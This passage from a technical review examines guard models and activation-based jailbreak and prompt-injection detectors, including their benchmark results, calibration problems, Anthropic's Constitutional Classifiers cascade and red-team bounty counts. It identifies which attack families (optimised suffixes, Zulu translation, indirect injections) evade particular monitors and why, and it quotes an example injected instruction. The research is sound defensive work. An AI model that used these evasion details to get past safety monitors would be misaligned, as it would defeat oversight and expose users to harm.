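A guard that catches 95% of the hazards on its list and nothing else would catch only 57% of the harmful texts in a benchmark where the list covers 60% of them. Llama Guard's results in the 14-guard comparison resemble this pattern, as it caught most requests for dangerous help and most violent texts but only 12% of profanity.

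Policy mismatch is a less convincing explanation for GPT-OSS Safeguard's low detection rate. Harsh and colleagues gave it policy prompts based on the benchmark's own categories, and it still flagged only a quarter of the harmful texts. The prompts may have been worded too narrowly, or the guard may have applied them badly.

The Qwen team's results isolate the effect of policy more cleanly because the team scored the same 4B guard twice on each dataset, changing only whether "controversial" counted as unsafe.

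| Dataset | F1, controversial = unsafe | F1, controversial = safe |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 90.8% | 76.3% |
| ToxicChat | 69.5% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.3% | 80.7% |

The stricter setting did better on Aegis, and the looser one did better on the other two datasets, which label harm more permissively. The published average of 89.3% uses the better setting for each of seven datasets. A developer has to choose one setting before knowing what users will send, and with either setting fixed, the average is about 86%. That is slightly below the 87.0% average of PolyGuard, a competing guard that the 4B model otherwise beats.

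The team found less inconsistency between datasets when guards judged answers instead of prompts. This is possibly because some datasets allow borderline questions on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others require them to be blocked at the start.

Researchers have tried several ways to handle differences in harm categories and policies. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabels 32,460 samples from nine datasets under one list of 15 categories, using language models and human reviewers. *CourtGuard* (2026) checks which labels change under a different policy, and notes that a changed label doesn't make the original benchmark wrong. *AprielGuard* (2025) avoids comparing categories and separately reports only whether a guard detects harmful content and whether it detects attacks. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests a guard on the same image under two policies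 that require different answers, and gives credit only if both answers are right.

Giving the guard the benchmark's own list shows how much of a poor result is due to a policy mismatch. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) did this with Llama Guard 4. The guard's AUROC rose from 0.913 to 0.928 on harmful tasks that an attacker had split into parts, but stayed at about 0.80 on prompt injection. The mismatch therefore explained some of the guard's weakness on split tasks but none of it on prompt injection. AUROC doesn't show whether the new list changed how many texts the guard flagged at its default threshold.

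### Prompt injection and the 7–37% figure

A jailbreak comes from the user, whereas in a prompt injection an attacker tries to replace the instructions an application or its user has given. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. The user may be innocent, and the instruction may contain nothing on a hazard list. For example, "Send the user's search history to this address" would be an ordinary request if it came from the user.

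Promptfoo's *LLM Guardrail Benchmark Lies*, an entry in a catalogue of AI system weaknesses, reports that two Meta guards detected as few as 7–37% of indirect injections and tool-use attacks. The figures come from Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tested three systems.

| Type of text | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% |
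| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Injections in tool results | Not run | Not run | 21.5% |
| Harmless texts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

The 7% comes from a general-purpose language model that Fomin prompted to act as a judge, not from either of Meta's guards. The guards detected 27% and 37% of indirect injections. Fomin couldn't run them on the dataset of attacks through tool results because Llama Guard 3 accepts only alternating user and assistant messages, and Prompt Guard 2 reads plain text without the structure that marks a tool's output.

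The judge's result also depended heavily on its instructions. In a separate test of four prompts, its detection rate on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that reached 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts. With three worked examples in the prompt, the judge detected 46% of injections and flagged 3.5% of harmless texts.

Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests, which supports the view that Llama Guard's low recall in the 14-guard comparison depended heavily on the kind of text. The two studies tested different versions of the guard, but in both it caught more than 90% of plain requests for dangerous help.

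### Testing on a dataset that the classifier has never seen

For his main experiment, Fomin trained his own classifiers, which were activation probes on four open models. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 attacks and harmless texts. An ordinary evaluation mixes the datasets, trains on one part and tests on the rest, so the classifier has already seen texts from the same sources as the test texts.

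Fomin instead uses leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains on all the datasets except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 with this method. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The ordinary test is easier partly because a classifier can learn where a text came from instead of what makes it an attack. Of Fomin's 17 datasets, counting two similar ones as one, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts. A classifier that recognises the format of an office email can therefore label most emails from a harmless collection correctly without learning anything about attacks. A separate classifier identified a text's source from the activations with 89% accuracy.

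Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a better balance of attacks and harmless texts, so the single-label datasets explain only part of the drop. Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier rely less on the source, and none improved overall accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

Some of the drop may instead come from inconsistent labels. Accuracy fell most, from 94.5% to 69.1%, on the jayavibhav/prompt-injection dataset. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, a guide from the security company HiddenLayer, lists that dataset under "Use With Caution". If its labels follow unusual rules, a classifier can learn those rules only by training on it. Relabelling a sample from each dataset under one policy would separate labelling problems from a real failure to recognise new attacks.

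Holding out one dataset can also be too easy a test when a similar one stays in the training data. Fomin's probe detected 71.1% of openly harmful requests when he held out the two datasets of such requests one at a time, but 44.6% when he held out both. For jailbreaks, accuracy barely changed, from 70.8% to 69.8%.

The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 doesn't apply to Prompt Guard 2 or Llama Guard 3, which Fomin tested as Meta released them. Measuring the same effect for those guards would require retraining them repeatedly, leaving out a different data source each time. A developer who can't do that can still test a released guard on recent examples from their own service, which are less likely to resemble its training data. The guard's threshold also needs testing on those examples.

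## Detectors that read the model's activations, at a fixed false-alarm budget

Unlike guard models, some detectors use the protected model's own computation. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four such detectors, with a perplexity filter for comparison, at thresholds meant to allow 5% or 1% false positives. Several of the detectors ranked attacks well above harmless prompts but missed almost every prompt in some attack families.

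The tests covered four open chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B) and twelve sets of published jailbreaks, including optimised suffixes, translation into Zulu, split requests and persuasive rewording. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones. The tests also used the published prompts without adapting them to the detectors. Attackers who do adapt their prompts, covered later with the seven stacked safeguards, are harder to detect.

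### How each detector scores a prompt

The simplest of the four is a linear activation probe. Tehabsim and colleagues trained it on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, using the model layer that worked best in cross-validation. The training data included none of the twelve attack families.

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the model leans towards refusing. It takes the activations at the prompt's last token and converts them, layer by layer, into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. It then compares these scores with a vector that has a 1 for each refusal word, such as "sorry" or "cannot", and a 0 for every other word. The detector's score is roughly the sum of the similarities over the most informative layers. Jiang and colleagues designed it mainly for models that process images as well as text, and Tehabsim and colleagues used a text-only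 adaptation.

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), also included in the comparison of thirteen guardrails, uses gradients instead of activations and builds its reference from only two safe and two unsafe prompts. The official version is for Llama-2, so Tehabsim and colleagues had to port it to the other three models. They warn against treating their results as a ranking of detectors, because a poor score for a ported or adapted detector may reflect the adaptation.

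MTK, short for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, follows a prompt through all the model's layers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, expect a harmless prompt to stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, while a jailbreak starts near harmful ones and drifts towards harmless ones in later layers. The method has three steps:

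1. Store the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts at each layer.
2. At each layer, sort all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt, and average the positions of the ten nearest harmless ones.
3. Give the resulting list of averages, one per layer, to an isolation forest. This is an algorithm that measures how unusual a data point is by how few random splits separate it from the rest. It learns what is usual from harmless prompts only.

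The average position at a layer is

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × Σ mⱼ

where k is 10 and mⱼ is the number of harmful reference prompts that are closer to the new prompt than its j-th nearest harmless one. If no harmful prompts come first, r is 5.5. The isolation forest flags unusual patterns, so a high r doesn't always mean a high score, and an attack with an ordinary pattern can get past it.

The perplexity filter uses only the text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) applied it to windows of ten tokens, so that a long, fluent request couldn't hide a short string of gibberish by lowering the average perplexity. This windowed filter caught every optimised suffix in the paper's test.

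### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. With a 5% budget, ten of these prompts score above the threshold. They then measured false positives on 500 harmless user prompts from ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
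| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's false-positive rate was between 2.3 and 5.4 times the budget. A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. Results were similar on WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, where 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded 5%.

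For MTK and the linear probe, this is partly because 300 of their harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly. New Dolly prompts resemble those and get low scores, so the threshold ends up too low for other prompts. That can't be the full explanation, because GradSafe has no Dolly prompts in its reference and still reached 30.4% on Mistral. Real users also send more varied text. For perplexity filters, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can look improbable enough to cause false alarms.

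The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the difference. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat and got a lower false-positive rate than with Dolly. Thresholds from ToxicChat and WildChat also worked better on each other's prompts than thresholds from Dolly did, though not perfectly.

Calibrating on real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell too. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate over the twelve families dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. Detection of GCG attacks fell just as much. Zhang and colleagues had used GCG to demonstrate MTK, reporting 95% detection at a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues nearly matched that with a Dolly threshold, which caught 39 of 42 GCG prompts, but the ToxicChat threshold caught only 18.

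The same problem affects *SpecGuard* (2026), a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Its signal remained usable across chat, mathematics, coding and summarisation, but each needed a different threshold. The paper recommends recalibrating on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for every type of task. For a similar reason, Kramár and colleagues made their tests of probes for Gemini stricter by choosing thresholds on one set of data and measuring errors only on data of a different kind.

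### High AUROC with low detection

MTK's AUROC was above 0.84 for every attack family on every model, but its detection rates ranged from almost nothing to 100% with thresholds set from real prompts. The table gives AUROC followed by the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm budget for five of the twelve families, each with 500 prompts.

| Attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
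| SAA (template with an optimised suffix) | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu (translation) | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved readable prompts) | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |

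On Llama-2, SAA has a slightly higher AUROC than PAIR, yet MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts and 76.8% of PAIR prompts. This can happen when one family's scores bunch just below the threshold while another's are spread out, as in the earlier AUROC example.

Suppose a detector gives 100 harmless prompts the scores 1 to 100, one each. A 5% false-alarm budget puts the threshold at 95, so the detector flags the five that score above it. Two attack families of ten prompts each might score as follows.

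| | Attack scores | AUROC | Detected at 5% | Detected at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunched family | All ten at 94.5 | 0.94 | 0% | 100% |
| Spread family | Eight at 101, two at 70.5 | 0.94 | 80% | 80% |

In the spread family, eight attacks score higher than all 100 harmless prompts and two score higher than 70 of them, so the family has the same AUROC as the bunched one. If the false-alarm budget rises to 6%, an attack only has to outscore 94 of the harmless prompts to be flagged, and the detector catches the entire bunched family.

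MTK's scores for SAA on Llama-2 follow almost the same pattern. At the calibrated threshold, the detector flagged 27 of 500 harmless prompts (5.4%) and 11.4% of the attacks. At a threshold that flagged 38 harmless prompts (7.6%), it caught all the attacks. If attack and harmless scores both followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would mean about 72% detection at a 5% false-alarm budget, over six times the 11.4% that the detector caught at the calibrated threshold.

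Such a steep curve also makes the measured rate unstable. A slightly different sample of calibration prompts could move the threshold enough to change SAA detection on Llama-2 from poor to nearly complete. A new sample would be unlikely to fix the miss on Llama-3.

The 500 SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues also built a set of 850 prompts with different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When the researchers removed the optimised suffixes and kept everything else, detection rose to 93.5% and 96.9%. The suffix therefore causes much of the evasion on these two models, although nobody had optimised it to evade MTK.

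Other internal detectors have such gaps too. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for families of at least 50 prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%. They found at least one in 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model. With SAA excluded, nine combinations still had such a gap, and Zulu accounted for eight of the nine.

### Detection at a 1% budget

A 5% false-positive rate is too high for most services if a flag blocks the request, so Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds for a 1% rate. The table shows each detector's average detection rate over the twelve attack families.

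| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

The linear probe on Llama-3 had the highest average detection rate of any internal detector, at 41.6%. On the same model, MTK had a higher average AUROC (0.962 against 0.938) but caught less than half as many attacks. A developer who chose between the two by AUROC would have picked the weaker detector at this false-alarm budget.

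The actual false-positive rates differ from the 1% budget, which makes some of these comparisons unfair. MTK detected 36.9% of attacks on Vicuna but flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, twice the budget. The probe detected 41.6% on Llama-3 while flagging only 0.4% of harmless prompts, so a threshold closer to the budget might have caught more. The false-positive rates are also imprecise, because 1% of the 500 harmless test prompts is only five false alarms.

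The averages also depend on some very small samples. Three of the twelve families are versions of PAP, a persuasion attack, written by different models. They contain 19, 44 and 37 prompts, so 100 prompts determine a quarter of each average. On Llama-2 at the 5% budget, MTK detected 14 of the 19 prompts in the smallest set, a rate of 73.7% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 88%. The results for SAA and Zulu are much more precise because each has 500 prompts.

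At the 1% false-alarm budget, the internal detectors caught almost no SAA prompts. Thirteen of the 16 combinations of detector and model caught none, and the best, GradSafe on Vicuna, caught 9.8%. The perplexity filter caught all of them on three models and 25.2% on Vicuna. It was poor at detecting fluent attacks, as in the earlier guardrail comparison, but it caught many prompts from the attack family that the more complex detectors missed most. Running it alongside the linear probe, each at a 1% budget, would flag at most 2% of harmless prompts if neither exceeded its budget.

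### Changing the reference examples

A developer whose detector misses one attack family might give it examples of that family. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this on MTK by replacing 200 of its 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks. They then retrained the isolation forest and reset the threshold to the 5% budget. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts.

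Each table entry gives the detection rate for SAA, then the average for the other eleven families. All entries are averages over three sets of reference prompts.

| Model | Original references | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.0%, 55.5% | 70.6%, 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2%, 78.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 100%, 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8%, 47.2% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% |
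| Vicuna | 1.1%, 56.3% | 0.9%, 55.9% | 100%, 49.2% |

MTK's formula explains the improvement on Llama-3. With the original references, SAA prompts had fewer harmful references near them than harmless prompts had, so their pattern didn't stand out. The replacement references look like SAA attacks and should be closer to them than any harmless reference. If all 200 replacements ranked ahead of the ten nearest harmless references, those ten would have an average position r of 205.5 instead of 5.5. Few ordinary requests would produce such a pattern, so the isolation forest would give the attacks a high score.

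Detection of the other families fell by about six percentage points on Llama-3, for two likely reasons. The SAA-like prompts replaced 200 ordinary harmful prompts that may have helped to expose other attacks. The threshold, which all families share, may also have risen. If the new references make some harmless prompts look more unusual, the threshold has to rise to stay within the false-alarm budget, and attacks that scored just above the old threshold are no longer flagged. Adding the 200 examples without removing any would help to separate these effects. On Llama-2, the other families were detected about as well as with ordinary replacements, so there is little sign that the SAA-like examples themselves reduced detection.

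On Mistral, detection fell for SAA as well as for the other families. SAA prompts already had more harmful references near them than harmless prompts did on this model, so the new references could help less. The small fall in SAA detection may have little to do with the new references, because ordinary replacements lowered it almost as much. The fall from 47.2% to 9.5% on the other families is much harder to explain, and Tehabsim and colleagues don't identify its cause. The new references may also have been close to many harmless prompts, which would have raised the threshold for every family. This could be because MTK's published settings for Mistral unusually compare a prompt's activations with reference activations from a neighbouring layer. Comparing the harmless prompts' scores before and after the change would show whether the threshold was responsible.

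Even the random choice of reference prompts can change the detection rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the references for Mistral and kept the test prompts the same, SAA detection ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3% over 50 seeds. The 100% in the earlier table comes from the random seed in MTK's published settings. By average AUROC, the published seeds ranked first of about 50 on three of the models and second on Llama-2, so results from those seeds alone are likely to be better than a developer would get from a new random choice.

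Adding harmless examples to a detector's training data can also reduce detection. Zhang and colleagues retrained seven other detectors with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, to reduce false alarms on such prompts. For SaP, the false-alarm rate on these prompts fell from 3% to 1%, but detection of GCG fell from 73% to 41%. For SelfDefend, which uses a language model as a judge, the false-alarm rate fell from 55% to 26% and the detection rate stayed at 99%. So reducing false alarms doesn't always reduce detection, but a developer who retunes a detector needs to test it again on every attack family and on harmless traffic.

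### Ranking failures and threshold failures

A detector can miss an attack family because it scores the attacks no higher than harmless prompts. On Llama-3, the linear probe's AUROC for SAA was 0.586, close to chance. HiddenDetect's was 0.090, so a typical attack scored lower than about nine in ten harmless prompts. For either detector, a threshold low enough to catch most of the attacks would also flag a large share of harmless traffic.

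HiddenDetect measures signs of refusal inside the model, which would explain its result. Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal and delay it to later layers, so an attack that suppresses refusal well would get a low score. Reversing the score would catch SAA but miss attacks that HiddenDetect now ranks correctly.

Fixing a ranking failure requires different evidence, such as another detector or training examples from the missed family. For SAA, the perplexity filter provides it. Reading activations from a different position can also help, although the best position may vary by attack. Fomin trained probes without data from the source under test. On HarmBench requests, a probe that read the last token of the user's message detected 43%, and one that read the last token before the model's reply detected 65%. On a set of email injections, the first probe detected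 71% and the second 29%.

In a threshold failure, the attacks score higher than most harmless prompts, but too many harmless prompts score higher still. MTK's result for SAA on Llama-2 is one example, and a slightly larger false-alarm budget would fix it. If a false-positive rate of 7.6% is too high for blocking requests outright, the developer can send flagged prompts to a stronger classifier, as Anthropic does with the activation probe in its deployed cascade. The developer can also check which harmless prompts score highest. If many are of one type, such as pasted code, training the detector to score that type lower would allow a lower threshold for everything else.

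A classifier can miss an attack because it fails to rank the attack above harmless text or because its threshold is too high, and a low score alone doesn't show which. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three text classifiers for prompt injection at thresholds meant to allow 1% false positives. Under every change of attack type with enough misses to measure, the classifiers gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of 1% or less. Scores that low suggest a ranking failure, but a lower threshold could still catch many of the attacks if almost all harmless texts score even lower. To find out, a developer has to compare the scores of the missed attacks with those of harmless prompts from the same service.

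## A deployed cascade: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has developed a cascade for its Claude models in which an activation probe sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. It is meant only to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Two Anthropic papers describe how the design developed, how much computation it adds, how often it refuses real users and what happened when the company paid people to break it. Most of these figures are Anthropic's own.

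### The 2025 system

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on the large majority of harmful questions in a subject. Someone without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions, so an attack that works once would be much less useful to them than one that keeps working.

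The system starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of allowed content essential for limiting refusals of harmless questions.

A language model without refusal training writes questions for the categories on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic then varies these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents new attacks. The training data also includes harmless text from contractors, but no text from users. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the lists and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

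Anthropic used this data to train separate input and output classifiers. The output classifier reads only the answer and updates its score after every token, so the system can cut an answer off partway through. Sharma and colleagues got better results when the score at token t was the highest reached so far:

p(t) = max σ(z(s)), over all tokens s up to t

Here z(s) is the classifier's raw score at token s, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Harmless text later in the answer can't lower the score, just as the system can't undo a stop. The input classifier also blocks prompts meant to set up a coded answer, which the output classifier might not be able to decode.

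The paper's main results come from two versions of the system. The first was a prototype built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused substantially more requests than later versions.

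Sharma and colleagues then built classifiers that needed less compute, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and a constitution covering chemical weapons, and tested them automatically. The guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. These figures describe a different system from the one that people spent 3,000 hours attacking.

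One report from the prototype test looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that an error in its own software had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a problem. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2026 summary, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues report none for the prototype, so the two accounts may refer to different rounds of testing.

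Later testing found weaknesses caused by each classifier seeing only one side of the exchange. The attacks that exploited them also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues treat the gap between the two attacks as a warning that attackers could probably find versions that reduce accuracy less.

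### Reading the reply together with the prompt

In the redesign they published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the prompt as context. This required no special training, because Anthropic's standard input classifier also worked well as an exchange classifier. However, it used about 50% more compute, since a larger model now had to process the answers.

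To compare the designs, Anthropic paid people to look for a single strategy that would work on eight CBRN questions. A language model scored each answer against a checklist based on an unguarded model's answers. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of the eight answers scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Anthropic set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

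Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers. They found two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half as many per query. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and attackers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

### A cheap first stage

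The next version used two exchange classifiers. The larger one was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller was about a third of its size and cost. The small classifier screened all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to the large one.

This cut the system's compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but only part of the saving came from the cascade. The updated large classifier, with more efficient software, already cut compute by a factor of three when it ran alone, so the cascade contributed a further factor of roughly two.

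The small classifier accounted for most of the remaining compute. If running the large classifier on all the traffic uses 1 unit of compute, the small one uses about 0.33 units, and the large one uses 0.10 for its tenth of the traffic. The small classifier's share is therefore 77% of the total, which matches the figure in the paper.

Compute isn't the only thing that depends on the first stage. If it catches a share d₁ of attacks and the second stage would catch a share d₂ of the same attacks when used alone, the share that both catch lies within these limits:

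d₁ + d₂ − 1 ≤ detection rate ≤ the smaller of d₁ and d₂

The lower limit is zero if the sum is negative. Suppose the first stage catches 99% of attacks and the second 95%. Of 1,000 attacks, the second stage would catch 950 if it saw them all, but the first stage doesn't pass on ten. The system still catches 950 if the second stage would have missed those ten anyway, and 940 if it would have caught them all.

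| First stage | Second stage | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 94–95% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 99% | 98–99% |
| 70% | 95% | 65–70% |

Some tests measure the second stage only on attacks that the first has flagged. The cascade's detection rate is then a single value, 0.99 × 0.95, or 94.05%, rather than a range.

These percentages are illustrative. Cunningham and colleagues report only that they set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests. Even a first stage that really caught 99% of attacks in a test set could miss every attack from a family that made up 1% of the set. Those attacks would never reach the second stage, and an attacker who discovered the gap could use that family every time.

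The cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic. Of every million exchanges, about 100,000 went to the large classifier and 360 were refused, so the large classifier cleared more than 99% of what it received. Some of the 360 may have been real attempts to get dangerous help, so the false-positive rate may be lower than 0.036%.

### An activation probe instead of a small classifier

Cunningham and colleagues next tried using an activation probe to screen all the traffic. They calculate that a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

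A probe that scores an answer as the model writes it is hard to train because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless paragraph before one continues into dangerous instructions and the other into ordinary chemistry. Standard training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has appeared yet.

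The researchers made two changes to avoid this. They averaged the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag. They also gave each position t a weight in training that depends on its averaged score z(t):

w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ)

The sum covers all positions s in the exchange, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. If an opening scores −3 and a later passage scores 3, the opening gets about 0.2% of the weight and the later passage 99.8%. The probe can therefore treat a harmless opening as harmless even when the exchange later becomes harmful. In a harmless exchange, the weight falls on the passage that looks most dangerous, so training strongly penalises false alarms.

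The team tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people whose attacks had never been used in training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the one built on Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Using fewer layers, or leaving out either training change, made the probe worse.

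The 1.4% looks far better than the results for linear probes on open models, but Anthropic's probe had an easier task. It was trained on many jailbreaks on a narrow range of subjects and had access to the answers as well as the prompts. The 1.4% is also an attack success rate, so it doesn't mean that the probe detected 98.6% of the attacks.

### Do the probe and the classifier miss different attacks?

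An external classifier computes its own representation of the text, while the probe uses the protected model's internal representation. There is therefore some reason to expect the two to make different mistakes, and Cunningham and colleagues looked for such differences in two ways.

They first ranked the recorded attacks by each detector's score. The two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the Haiku-based classifier's, even though the probe had learned from labels produced by another classifier of the same general kind.

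Anthropic then combined detectors by averaging their raw scores. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let far fewer attacks succeed than either did alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped much less, although it took more compute. These results are stronger evidence of whether detectors complement each other than differences in how they rank attacks, because two detectors can rank attacks differently and still miss the same ones.

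The researchers chose the averaging weights on the test data, which could exaggerate the benefit. The exaggeration is probably small for the combination of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well. It is less clear whether the benefit comes from access to activations or just from combining two very different detectors. Adding an external classifier built on another company's model would help separate these explanations. The recorded attacks were also aimed at earlier systems, so they can't show how easily somebody could deliberately get past both detectors.

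The final system, designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs a probe on every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the external classifier also reads the exchange, and the decision depends on both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The final score depends on both the probe and the external classifier, so the classifier can't clear an exchange by itself, whereas in an ordinary cascade it could. Suppose the system flags any final score above zero, and the classifier gives an exchange −2, which alone would count as harmless. If the probe's score is 4, the final score is 1.3 and the system flags the exchange, but if the probe's score is 1, the final score is −0.35 and the system allows it. The probe still limits what the system can catch, because the classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe forwards.

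In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier. The table compares the system's costs with those of the earlier designs.

| Design | Compute, relative to separate classifiers | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
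| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe cascade | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.050% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the 2025 system. The fall is less than a third when measured from the 0.073% of their own newer version of the separate classifiers. The probe cascade also refuses slightly more than the two-stage cascade, so its main advantage is lower cost. If the separate classifiers still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the probe cascade would add less than 1%.

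### How much the red-teaming counts can support

Anthropic repeated the bounty programme for each design. This table shows exact 95% intervals calculated from the published counts, assuming that discoveries are independent.

| Design | Model protected | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) |
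| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) |
| Probe cascade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) |

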